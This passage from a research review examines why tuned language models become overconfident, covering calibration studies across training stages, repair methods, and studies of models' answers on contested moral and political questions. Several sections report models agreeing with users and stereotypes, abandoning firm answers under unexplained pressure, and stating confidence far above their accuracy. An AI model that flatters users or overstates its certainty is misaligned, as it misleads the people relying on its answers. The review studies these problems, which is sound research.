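*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested five pairs of base and tuned models on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. PopQA includes many questions about obscure people and works. Each model gave its most likely answer, and its confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A confident error is a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 95%.

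| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Confident errors, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 0.066 → 0.371 |

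The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. Part of this increase is harmless, because the tuned models also gave many more confident answers that were right. The share of confident answers that were wrong is a fairer measure, and it rose from 3% to 4% in the base models to 11% to 26% in the tuned ones. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of its confident answers.

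The tuned models were also less accurate, which would raise the ECE even if their confidence had stayed the same. But accuracy fell by only 8 to 11 percentage points, while the ECE rose by 24 to 36 points, so confidence must have risen as well.

The exact numbers are doubtful. In a second breakdown of the same questions, tuning raises accuracy in every model family listed. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of confident errors. For Qwen3-8B, tuning multiplies them by 35 in one place and by 10 in another. Confident errors still rise sharply in every version.

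Token probability is also an imperfect measure, since a model can favor one fact but split the probability among several ways of wording it. To check that the errors didn't result merely from picking the most likely tokens, Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error. In 68% of cases, the tuned model kept giving the same wrong answer.

They also tested whether the chat format, the markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's, was responsible. The table shows the number of confident errors with and without it:

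| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

With plain prompts, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so tuning must have changed the models themselves. But removing the chat format eliminated 49% of the increase in confident errors for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for LLaMA, so Huang and colleagues' counts don't support their claim that the change in the models caused most of the increase.

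The prompt format mattered much less in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), which tested six pairs of models on MMLU. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models with a plain prompt and 0.22 with the chat format. Tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, so a loss of knowledge can't explain this overconfidence. The effect varied widely between models, with ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma.

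### Which stage adds the overconfidence

To find out which stage of training worsened calibration, Huang and colleagues ran the same 22,267 questions on four successive versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, whose developers published a copy after each stage. Comparing only the base and finished models can't separate the effects of the stages. The answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so differences in length can't explain the results.

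| Stage | Confident and right | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% of questions | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Supervised fine-tuning quadrupled confident errors before any preference tuning. It accounted for a quarter of the overall increase in confident errors, about two fifths of the increase in the share of confident answers that were wrong, and nearly half the fall in entropy. These changes cannot come from mode-seeking in Tülu's own training, because supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL.

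Mode-seeking training could still contribute to overconfidence indirectly. Developers often take supervised examples from other tuned models, and a model that matches those examples perfectly will copy any narrowness in them. Narrowness caused by mode-seeking in an earlier model could therefore reach a later one through supervised training, which minimizes a forward KL. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that names synthetic data as one of the main causes of miscalibration. That is consistent with this explanation, but also with the earlier models being narrow for some other reason.

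DPO added more confident errors than any other stage. Both the mode-seeking argument and the sharpened target predict this, so these counts aren't evidence for one explanation over the other.

The pattern was different in Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. But the supervised model answered in sentences of about 11 tokens, and ordinary variation in words such as "the" lowers the average token probability. When Huang and colleagues reduced the confidence threshold from 95% to 80%, the supervised model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 versus 1,341).

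Grouping answers by meaning avoids this problem. Nakkiran and colleagues did this for a closely related set of models, also built on Mistral-7B, and found that the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the base and supervised versions. Most of the loss of calibration in this family of models therefore seems to come from preference tuning.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that, after supervised fine-tuning, confidence measures based on token probabilities tended to drift towards overconfidence, while those based on agreement between samples drifted towards underconfidence. Some of the overconfidence in Tülu's supervised version may therefore depend on the choice of measure.

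Supervised fine-tuning can improve calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. The model had already been through reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made its confidence less reliable.

Xie and colleagues attribute their calibration results to the forward KL, but their training data were also unusually helpful because they covered the same seven tasks as the test and included practice in judging whether an answer was right. A model trained on general instruction data doesn't learn how often it is right about trivia, so it can be overconfident on trivia questions even with the same objective.

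On-policy distillation is a useful comparison because it normally minimises a reverse KL. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the result with supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on the same mathematics problems. They measured confidence from token probabilities and used AUROC to assess how well it separated problems the model would solve from those it wouldn't. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

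Before the model began to reason, the average AUROC was 0.59 for the starting model, 0.64 after distillation, 0.53 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.32 after RLVR. Early confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones best after distillation, even though distillation used reverse KL. Later in the reasoning, however, the distilled model could be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks answers, so a model can score well and still be far too confident overall.

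### Other causes of overconfidence

Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way DPO learns from each comparison. Let Δ be the amount by which tuning has shifted the log-odds towards the preferred answer. DPO's loss on that pair is

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where σ(βΔ) is the implied probability that a rater prefers that answer. If ten raters had judged the pair and split eight to two, the total loss would be lowest at a finite Δ, where this probability was 80%. But most pairs have only one recorded choice, and then the loss keeps falling however large Δ becomes. The target for such a pair is infinitely one-sided, and only the limited amount of training and the model's need to fit other pairs hold it back.

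More training should make the model more overconfident, and at first it did. When Huang and colleagues ran DPO repeatedly over the same comparisons, Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors after one pass and 2,409 after eight. Its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. After ten passes, confident errors had dropped to 2,137, although the expected calibration error (ECE) was still rising. Qwen3-8B's overconfidence didn't escalate like this, so DPO doesn't always have this effect.

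*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes how preference collapse, in which a model learns to favour the preferred answer more strongly than people do, could affect factual questions. The model may put nearly all its probability on one option in a multiple-choice question, whether or not that option is right. On this account, the overconfidence again comes from an exaggerated preference, so it doesn't require a restricted approximation that has lost a peak.

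Training can also reward confidence directly. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often score confident-sounding answers higher whether or not they are right. A language model trained on such scores will become more assertive whichever divergence the training uses.

Another explanation is that training on one text also changes the model's predictions on others. The last layer of a language model converts a list of internal features into a score for each token. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, shows that when training raises a token's score in one context, it also tends to raise that score wherever the features point in a similar direction. Features from different texts were quite similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the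 same direction. Since the model usually samples tokens that already have high probability, rewarding them concentrates its predictions further, on many other texts as well as the one that earned the reward. Penalising samples has the opposite effect, so the overall result depends on the mix of rewards.

Overconfidence can also depend on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models a question with an answer, presented as either the model's own or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they measured confidence. The answers and the models' parameters were the same in both versions, so this part of the overconfidence comes from how the conversation presented the answer. Training may still have taught the models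 to be more confident in whatever the assistant has said.

### Stated confidence and recent models

Most users never see token probabilities, so the confidence a model states may matter more in practice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured both on MMLU. Averaging their results over the six pairs of models gives these calibration errors:

| Version | Token probabilities | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|
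| Base | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Tuned, chat format | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Stated confidence was much worse calibrated at every stage, including before tuning. But the test was also harder, because the models had to rate each of the four options separately, and three are always wrong. A model that said 90% every time would have an ECE of 0.65, close to the tuned models' average. The models seem to have endorsed nearly any answer presented as their own. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that tuned models' stated percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities, so which measure is better calibrated depends on the task and the prompt.

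Newer commercial models do better on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested several generations of them:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 |
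| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 |
| GPT-5, standard setting | 76.6% | 0.067 |

Among the larger models, the newer versions of Claude and Gemini were better calibrated. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement, since Claude Opus 4.6 had half the expected calibration error (ECE) of Opus 4.5 but was only 1.5 percentage points more accurate. Extensively tuned models can therefore be fairly well calibrated, although a human tester had the lowest ECE.

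A low average calibration error can hide overconfidence on harder tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. On one set of 123 answers in that range, its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. It made 21 errors, while its stated confidence implied about two. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels.

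Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a more powerful version, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on unsolved mathematics. The model chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and gave each a probability of success. An audit excluded 13, and the model tried to settle the other 87. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.714, so even on research problems its confidence was somewhat useful for predicting which attempts would succeed.

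### After training on checked answers

RLVR often has no KL penalty, and so no reverse KL, but it still makes models more confident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98% during training.

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes overconfidence worse, but their results are mixed. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 using token probabilities and from 0.435 to 0.372 using stated confidence. In both cases, accuracy rose by 11 percentage points, which more than offset the increase in confidence. They rely on a measure that counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. By that measure, overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities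 but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence.

In the CARE-RFT experiments, by contrast, GRPO on mathematics problems raised the ECE on general factual questions, where accuracy had fallen. RLVR may therefore improve average calibration on the kind of problem it trains on and worsen it on other questions, because confidence rises on both but accuracy rises only on the kind it trains on.

A mixture of correct answers earns the same average mark as a single correct answer. This contradicts Ma and colleagues' further argument that any model that maximises its average mark must put all its probability on one correct answer.

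### Repairs

Several repairs work well, and they act on different parts of training. The table gives the ECE with and without each one. The models and tests differ between rows, so the rows aren't comparable.

| Repair | Tested on | ECE without | ECE with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Multiple-choice questions | 0.142–0.201 | 0.024–0.065 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the tested tasks | Seven tasks | 0.163 | 0.034 |
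| Bounded margins, one pass of DPO | Trivia | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| Bounded margins, eight passes of DPO | Trivia | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| Brier-score reward | Mathematics, stated confidence | 0.372 | 0.139 |
| Separate reward for confidence | Mathematics, stated confidence | 0.372 | 0.128 |

The first method, by Xiao, Hou and colleagues, further trains a preference-tuned model on multiple-choice questions with known answers. A stronger version groups the questions by the model's confidence, measures its accuracy in each group, and trains the confidence towards that accuracy. This version is for models that have trained so long for accuracy that, in the researchers' analysis, perfect calibration is impossible without losing some accuracy. They find that preference-tuned models usually haven't reached this point and can be calibrated without that loss.

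Label smoothing acts earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Normally the training target gives the recorded token 100% of the probability. Label smoothing gives it slightly less and spreads the rest over other tokens. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that this reduced calibration error in every model tested, with almost no effect on accuracy. The training still minimises a forward KL, so the improvement comes entirely from the changed target.

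Huang and colleagues' bounded margin caps βΔ, so DPO stops pushing two answers apart once the gap is large enough. The cap is 3.8 when the reference model is certain, which corresponds to a 97.8% preference, and lower when it is uncertain. After eight passes, the cap reduced confident errors by 35%, from 2,409 to 1,559. After one pass, it reduced them by between 2% and 11%, depending on the starting model, because few gaps had reached the cap. The method therefore mainly protects against excessive training. Slocum and colleagues' extra entropy weight also softens DPO's target, and it improved calibration while keeping the reverse KL.

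The last two rows of the table show RLVR with an added calibration reward. One uses Damani and colleagues' Brier-score reward, which reduced the ECE from 0.372 to 0.139 in tests by Ma and colleagues, but accuracy was 56.5%, slightly below ordinary GRPO's 57.4%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. In an overconfident model, changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence, which the calibration reward pushes down.

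The paper's own method, DCPO, applies the accuracy reward only to the reasoning and the answer, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. It reached an accuracy of 60.8% with an ECE of 0.128. The calibration reward is based on the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a blend of whether this answer was right, scored 1 or 0, and how often the model's other attempts at the question were right. If the reward used only the score for this answer, it would be an improper scoring rule, because a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by stating 100%. Leaving out either part of the blend raised the ECE.

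*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfidence, and two rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration. Other models and data sets showed similar trends.

A proper reward can still fail if the model rarely outputs low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models almost always give one of a few high confidence values, and continue to do so throughout reinforcement learning. If a model never outputs "40%", training cannot reward that answer when it is right. Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, using examples that cover the whole range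 of confidence and reflect how often the model solves each question.

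## Tuned models on contested moral and political questions

Researchers can count a model's mistakes on factual questions, but contested questions have no agreed answers, so most studies compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers. This comparison only partly tests premise 5, because a model's answers can vary much less than the public's even if the model isn't certain of any of them. Some studies look for other signs of doubt, such as whether a model chooses "undecided" when that option is available, or whether its answer stays the same after an irrelevant change to the question.

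### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas that earlier researchers had put to people, in which two patients need the same kidney and the model has to choose one. In the main experiment, the patients can differ in age, how much they drink and how many relatives depend on them. They differ in only one of these ways in nine of the 14 scenarios, and the other five involve trade-offs. Each model went through the whole set 60 times at a temperature of 1.

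When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally made the same choice as most people, but their answers were much more uniform. Across all 14 scenarios, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B (two answers out of 840) to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models' percentages seem to count departures from each model's own usual choice. Claude, unlike most people, preferred patients with fewer dependants, and if its answers were measured against the human majority, even one such scenario out of 14 would have added about 7 points.

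Another set of scenarios separated easy cases from controversial ones. When one patient had the advantage on every factor, more than 90% of people usually chose that patient, and so did the models. When people were divided, most models often favoured the patient whom most people rejected. These models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people cared more about how long each patient had waited. Exaggerating a majority view can't explain these reversals, unless the raters who helped train the models weigh these factors differently from the people in the study.

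The models also applied simpler rules than people did. In 28 comparisons that 289 people had also judged, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People usually did too, but they sometimes chose the older one if the younger patient drank heavily and had a serious illness.

The 17.3% mostly reflects differences between people, each of whom may have been quite sure, whereas 60 runs of one model are more like asking one person 60 times. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult the same model repeatedly, so its spread of answers is what matters in practice. That is a good reason to care about how uniform the answers are, even though uniformity doesn't measure the model's confidence.

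Their test of indecision is better evidence. When they added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it regularly and the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, and tested them on ten more decisions by each person. The best model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy. A decision tree, a much simpler method trained only on these data, reached 78%, so most of the remaining error probably comes from disagreement between people that neither method could predict.

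With the coin available, the fine-tuned models did express indecision, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their undecided answers came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. These figures don't show that the models were undecided too often or too rarely. If people flipped the coin in 25% of cases, a model that flipped it equally often but at random would be wrong in 75% of its undecided answers and would miss 75% of the cases where people were undecided.

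All nine models in the main experiments were finished products that differed in training data, raters and instructions, and the study had no untuned versions to compare them with. It therefore shows a difference between models and people but does not establish that any particular part of training caused it.

### Opinion surveys before and after tuning

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared base and tuned models with opinion polls. They measured the probability that each of nine models gave to each option in 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, typically gave one option a probability above 99%. For example, it gave more than 99% to approving of President Joe Biden, although many Democrats did not approve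 of him.

The model's answers looked like the most common views of liberals and moderates, without the dissent within those groups. To test this, Santurkar and colleagues lowered the temperature of each group's real answers. The sharpened tuning target does the same to raters' preferences. The result fits sharpening well as an explanation, but other causes could have contributed.

The choice of raters may have influenced the opinions that tuned models express. OpenAI's tuned models moved towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans. The raters OpenAI described for its earlier InstructGPT model were mostly young people with degrees, and almost none were over 65. Results also varied with the training recipe. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement with political moderates fell from 0.79 for OpenAI's base model to 0.71 for text-davinci-003, but only from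 0.81 to 0.80 for AI21 Labs' models. The companies' data, raters and methods all differed, so the study can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the training objective.

Sorensen and colleagues made a similar comparison on 741 questions from international surveys, using Jensen-Shannon distance to measure how far the models' answers were from people's. The table compares the open models with Americans, whose answers had an average entropy of 0.99. The developers of Alpaca and Tulu used only supervised fine-tuning.

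| Model, before → after tuning | Entropy | Distance from Americans | Distance after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 1.38 → 1.15 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 1.38 → 0.67 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.62 |
| LLaMA2 7B → Chat | 1.20 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| LLaMA2 13B → Chat | 1.19 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B → Instruct | 1.40 → 0.81 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.61 |

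Tuning lowered the entropy and increased the distance from people's answers in every row. The base models weren't well calibrated either. Their answers were more spread out than people's, so some narrowing should have improved the match. Gemma's entropy ended up closer to the human figure than it began, but its distance from people's answers grew because it often concentrated its probability on options that people didn't favour.

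The last column shows a control in which Sorensen and colleagues randomly reassigned each model's probabilities to the answer options. This leaves the entropy unchanged but destroys the information about which answers are popular. All the distances grew, so the original probabilities did contain some information about public opinion. But the gap between base and tuned models was at least as large after shuffling. The tuned models' lower entropy is therefore enough to explain the gap, and tuning may not have made the models any worse at predicting which answers people prefer.

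Tulu had no preference tuning, yet its entropy was half that of the base model, so mode-seeking in Tulu's own training can't explain the drop. The LLaMA2 and Gemma comparisons can't isolate the effect of the training objective because they combine supervised tuning, preference tuning, and the developers' data and instructions.

### Moral dilemmas in 2023 and 2026

If a model were unsure only where people are unsure, it would answer easy moral questions firmly and hard ones less firmly. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests this with MoralChoice, a survey of 687 easy scenarios and 680 hard ones. In an easy scenario, a driver must decide whether to stop for a pedestrian, while in a hard one, someone must decide whether to help a terminally ill mother who wants to die. Each scenario offers two actions, and the researchers varied the wording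 and the order of the options.

Most of the 28 models chose the sensible action in easy cases and were uncertain in hard ones. Seven, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude, were much firmer in the hard cases, favoring one action over the other by about 80 to 20 on average. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that preference tuning was the cause, because the less certain open models had only had supervised training on academic tasks. But one of the seven, Google's Flan-T5-XL, had also had that kind of supervised training.

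Some of the other models may have seemed more uncertain than they were. If a model gave no valid answer to one version of a question, the researchers recorded that version as 50/50. A model that always picked the first option would also average 50/50 across both orders of the options. To check for this, the researchers measured consistency separately, and found that several small OpenAI models were confident on each version of a question but gave contradictory answers between versions.

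Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, repeated the survey with 302 of the hard scenarios and 22 tuned models from six developers. For 19 of the 22 models, the typical probability of choosing the action that breaks a moral rule was below 50%. For most developers, this probability had fallen below 25% in the newer models, so these models usually followed the rule in dilemmas that had divided most models in 2023. Letting the models reason first made little difference.

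This is the clearest sign that models have become firmer on hard moral questions, but every model in both surveys was already tuned, and developers changed their data, safety rules and training methods between 2023 and 2026. A model that refuses to help with a suicide may be following a company rule about self-harm, in which case its firmness is weak evidence of how it weighs the moral arguments. A firm answer may also be one that many people share. Sauter and Schirmer asked 132 people about 20 of the scenarios, with the options of following the rule, breaking it or calling the case ambiguous. The closest model, GPT-4o mini, matched their answers on 13.

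A model can also concentrate probability on a moderate answer, so a more predictable model does not necessarily hold more extreme positions. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) asked eight models for moral judgements on a seven-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most likely position an average probability of 98%, but across questions those positions were spread evenly over the scale. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave its most likely position an average of about 69%, yet it chose the ends of the scale more often than any other model.

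### Training a model to take one side

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of training. Its 2,953 questions concern everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, and each has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values. Other questions set individual choice against duty to a group, or respect for authority against an equal say for everyone. For each of six such oppositions, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards one side and another copy towards the other.

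In the main runs, every training example favoured the same side, so disagreement between raters played no part. The researchers increased the amount of training while keeping the questions and instructions the same. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even those about work and family, two subjects the training had left out. They also increasingly took the trained side when answering in their own words. RLHF and DPO pushed the default answers in the same direction.

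This is strong evidence that one-sided training produces one-sided answers, but it does little to show that reverse KL is the cause. Supervised fine-tuning uses forward KL and still collapsed, because its target gave one answer all the probability. In the RLHF runs, the researchers calculated the objective exactly for the two options, so sampling error couldn't have eliminated the rarer one. Instead, the target itself became more one-sided as beta fell. Dierking and colleagues caution that the strength of training isn't comparable across methods, so the experiments can't show which method narrows a model fastest.

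They also measured steerability, which is whether a model can take a particular side when told to. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions to take each side. The models were highly steerable at first, but with more training they more often gave the trained answer regardless of the instructions. With RLHF and DPO, a smaller beta made this worse.

Steerability gives evidence about a model's beliefs that its default answers don't, since an adviser who always recommends the same option can usually still explain the case for the other one. In most cases where steering failed, the models could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the view in the prompt. Refusal to follow the instruction accounted for only a small share of failures. Steerability declined later in free-form answers, and some models that could no longer pick the opposing option could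 still argue for it.

Dierking and colleagues easily reversed this loss in Llama-3.1 models whose steerability had fallen almost to zero. After brief training to match answers with views, the models' steerability rose above 90%, while their default answers stayed largely the same. The training questions resembled the steering prompts, which may have helped. Even so, the quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had mostly made knowledge of the other side hard to reach rather than erasing it.

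*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) kept the preference data the same and tested four small models before tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, and after either DPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The share of clearly wrong acts that the models failed to condemn fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for part of the improvement. The design separates the stages well, but it didn't test contested questions. Every act was clearly wrong, so a model that condemned everything would have scored perfectly.

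The same models' agreement with stereotypes about demographic groups rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, mainly during supervised fine-tuning. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that the models learned from the helpfulness data to agree with users. If so, the models' apparently firm opinions may partly reflect a tendency to agree.

Research on variety in general also finds that supervised fine-tuning plays a large role in reducing it. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, then traced a few open models through their training. Supervised fine-tuning did the most to make their answers resemble other models' answers, although part of that change came from learning to answer the question. DPO and reinforcement learning added little.

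*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the stage responsible for lost diversity can vary even among models trained with the same three-stage recipe. One line of models lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning. Another lost 38%, and DPO then removed more from that second line. The study links the larger loss to training answers that came from just two other models. Neither study was about moral questions, but both make it harder to blame preference tuning for all of a finished model's narrowness.

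A reward can also favour firmness directly. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model wrote arguments about moral dilemmas from literature, such as *Les Misérables*, and was trained by reinforcement learning to produce arguments that it judged better itself. After training, it stated obligations more decisively and with fewer caveats, but its moral judgement didn't improve to match. The reward for persuasive argument seems enough to explain this change.

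### Firm answers that change easily

If a model's firmness reflected well-founded confidence, its answers should stay the same when the question changes in irrelevant ways. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before moral questions, including the MoralChoice scenarios. Some stories were pleasant, such as a description of a picnic, and others were unpleasant, such as a description of a foul smell. The stories had no bearing on what was right in the scenario that followed.

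In easy scenarios, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the rule-following action in one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by an average of more than 30 percentage points compared with no story. Pleasant and neutral stories also made this model worse, so much of the effect probably came from having extra text in the prompt. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by an average of up to about 10 points across the models. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was often unaffected.

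Pressure from a user had larger effects. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any reasons. Some of the models' initial answers matched the benchmark and had a probability above 90%. When pushed towards a different answer, the models abandoned 41.2% of these on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones.

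Changing one's mind after hearing from experts can be reasonable. But someone who is 90% sure of an answer has odds of 9 to 1, so to change their mind, the experts' opinion would have to be at least nine times as likely if the other answer were right than if the first one were. An unexplained appeal to experts or a majority probably isn't such strong evidence on a moral question, so the high probabilities seem to have overstated how settled many of the answers were.

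Kim and Flanigan also conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad, because they followed both about equally often. That conclusion is weaker because, even without pressure, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, and guessing between two options would give 50%. If the benchmark's answers had so little to do with the models' own judgements, any model would respond in much the same way to pressure towards those answers and pressure away from them. The instability also varied a great deal between models. Misleading pressure changed 68% of the moral answers on which GPT-4o mini had matched the benchmark, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

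The spread of a model's answers gives some information about how stable its judgements are. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected 129,156 judgements from four models on personal conflicts that people had described on Reddit. The researchers edited the descriptions, changed who was telling the story, or added persuasive remarks. Judgements changed most often in morally ambiguous cases, and a model's consistency over repeated runs helped predict which judgements would change, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71. But in 37.9% of the dilemmas, judgements stayed the same under small changes in wording and changed when the point of view did, so repeating the question from one point of view would not have revealed the instability.

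Some sensitivity to context is reasonable. Sauter and Schirmer varied their dilemmas by involving a family member, describing the suffering more vividly, or spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it, and people's answers shifted by 8 to 12 points. The models with the strongest default answers shifted about as much as the others.

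These studies compare finished models, so they can't show whether reverse KL, the training data or something else made the answers fragile. They do give reason to doubt that a high probability on a moral question reflects a settled view. An output can be overconfident in this sense even if the model has no stable belief about the question.

### Several views in one reply

Most of these experiments force the model to choose one answer, which chatbot users rarely do. A model asked about assisted dying can set out the arguments on both sides, but a multiple-choice test can't record that response. Santurkar and colleagues note that developers had encouraged tuned models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, yet the models chose the survey's option to refuse as rarely as 1% or 2% of the time. The researchers leave open whether the opinions they measured would also appear in conversation.

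The format can distort the probabilities as well. Before training, Dierking and colleagues' models put 91% to 95% of their next-token probability on the letters A and B. After RLHF, that share was below 40% in most setups. The study compared only A and B, so its multiple-choice results cover a smaller share of what the models would have written after training. The free-form results are therefore important, and they also moved towards the trained side.

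Overton-pluralistic replies, which cover every reasonable view, need a different test. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people to find the main views on a question, excluding those that too few people consider reasonable, and checking how many of the remaining views appear in the model's reply. A low cut-off could give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one. They recommend that replies state how much support each view has, but note that language models do this poorly.

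Preference tuning could make a model's answers more balanced or more assertive, depending on which raters prefer. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer assertive answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead makes covering several views an explicit aim of reinforcement learning. A model trained this way wouldn't be overconfident just because it gave the same balanced reply every time.

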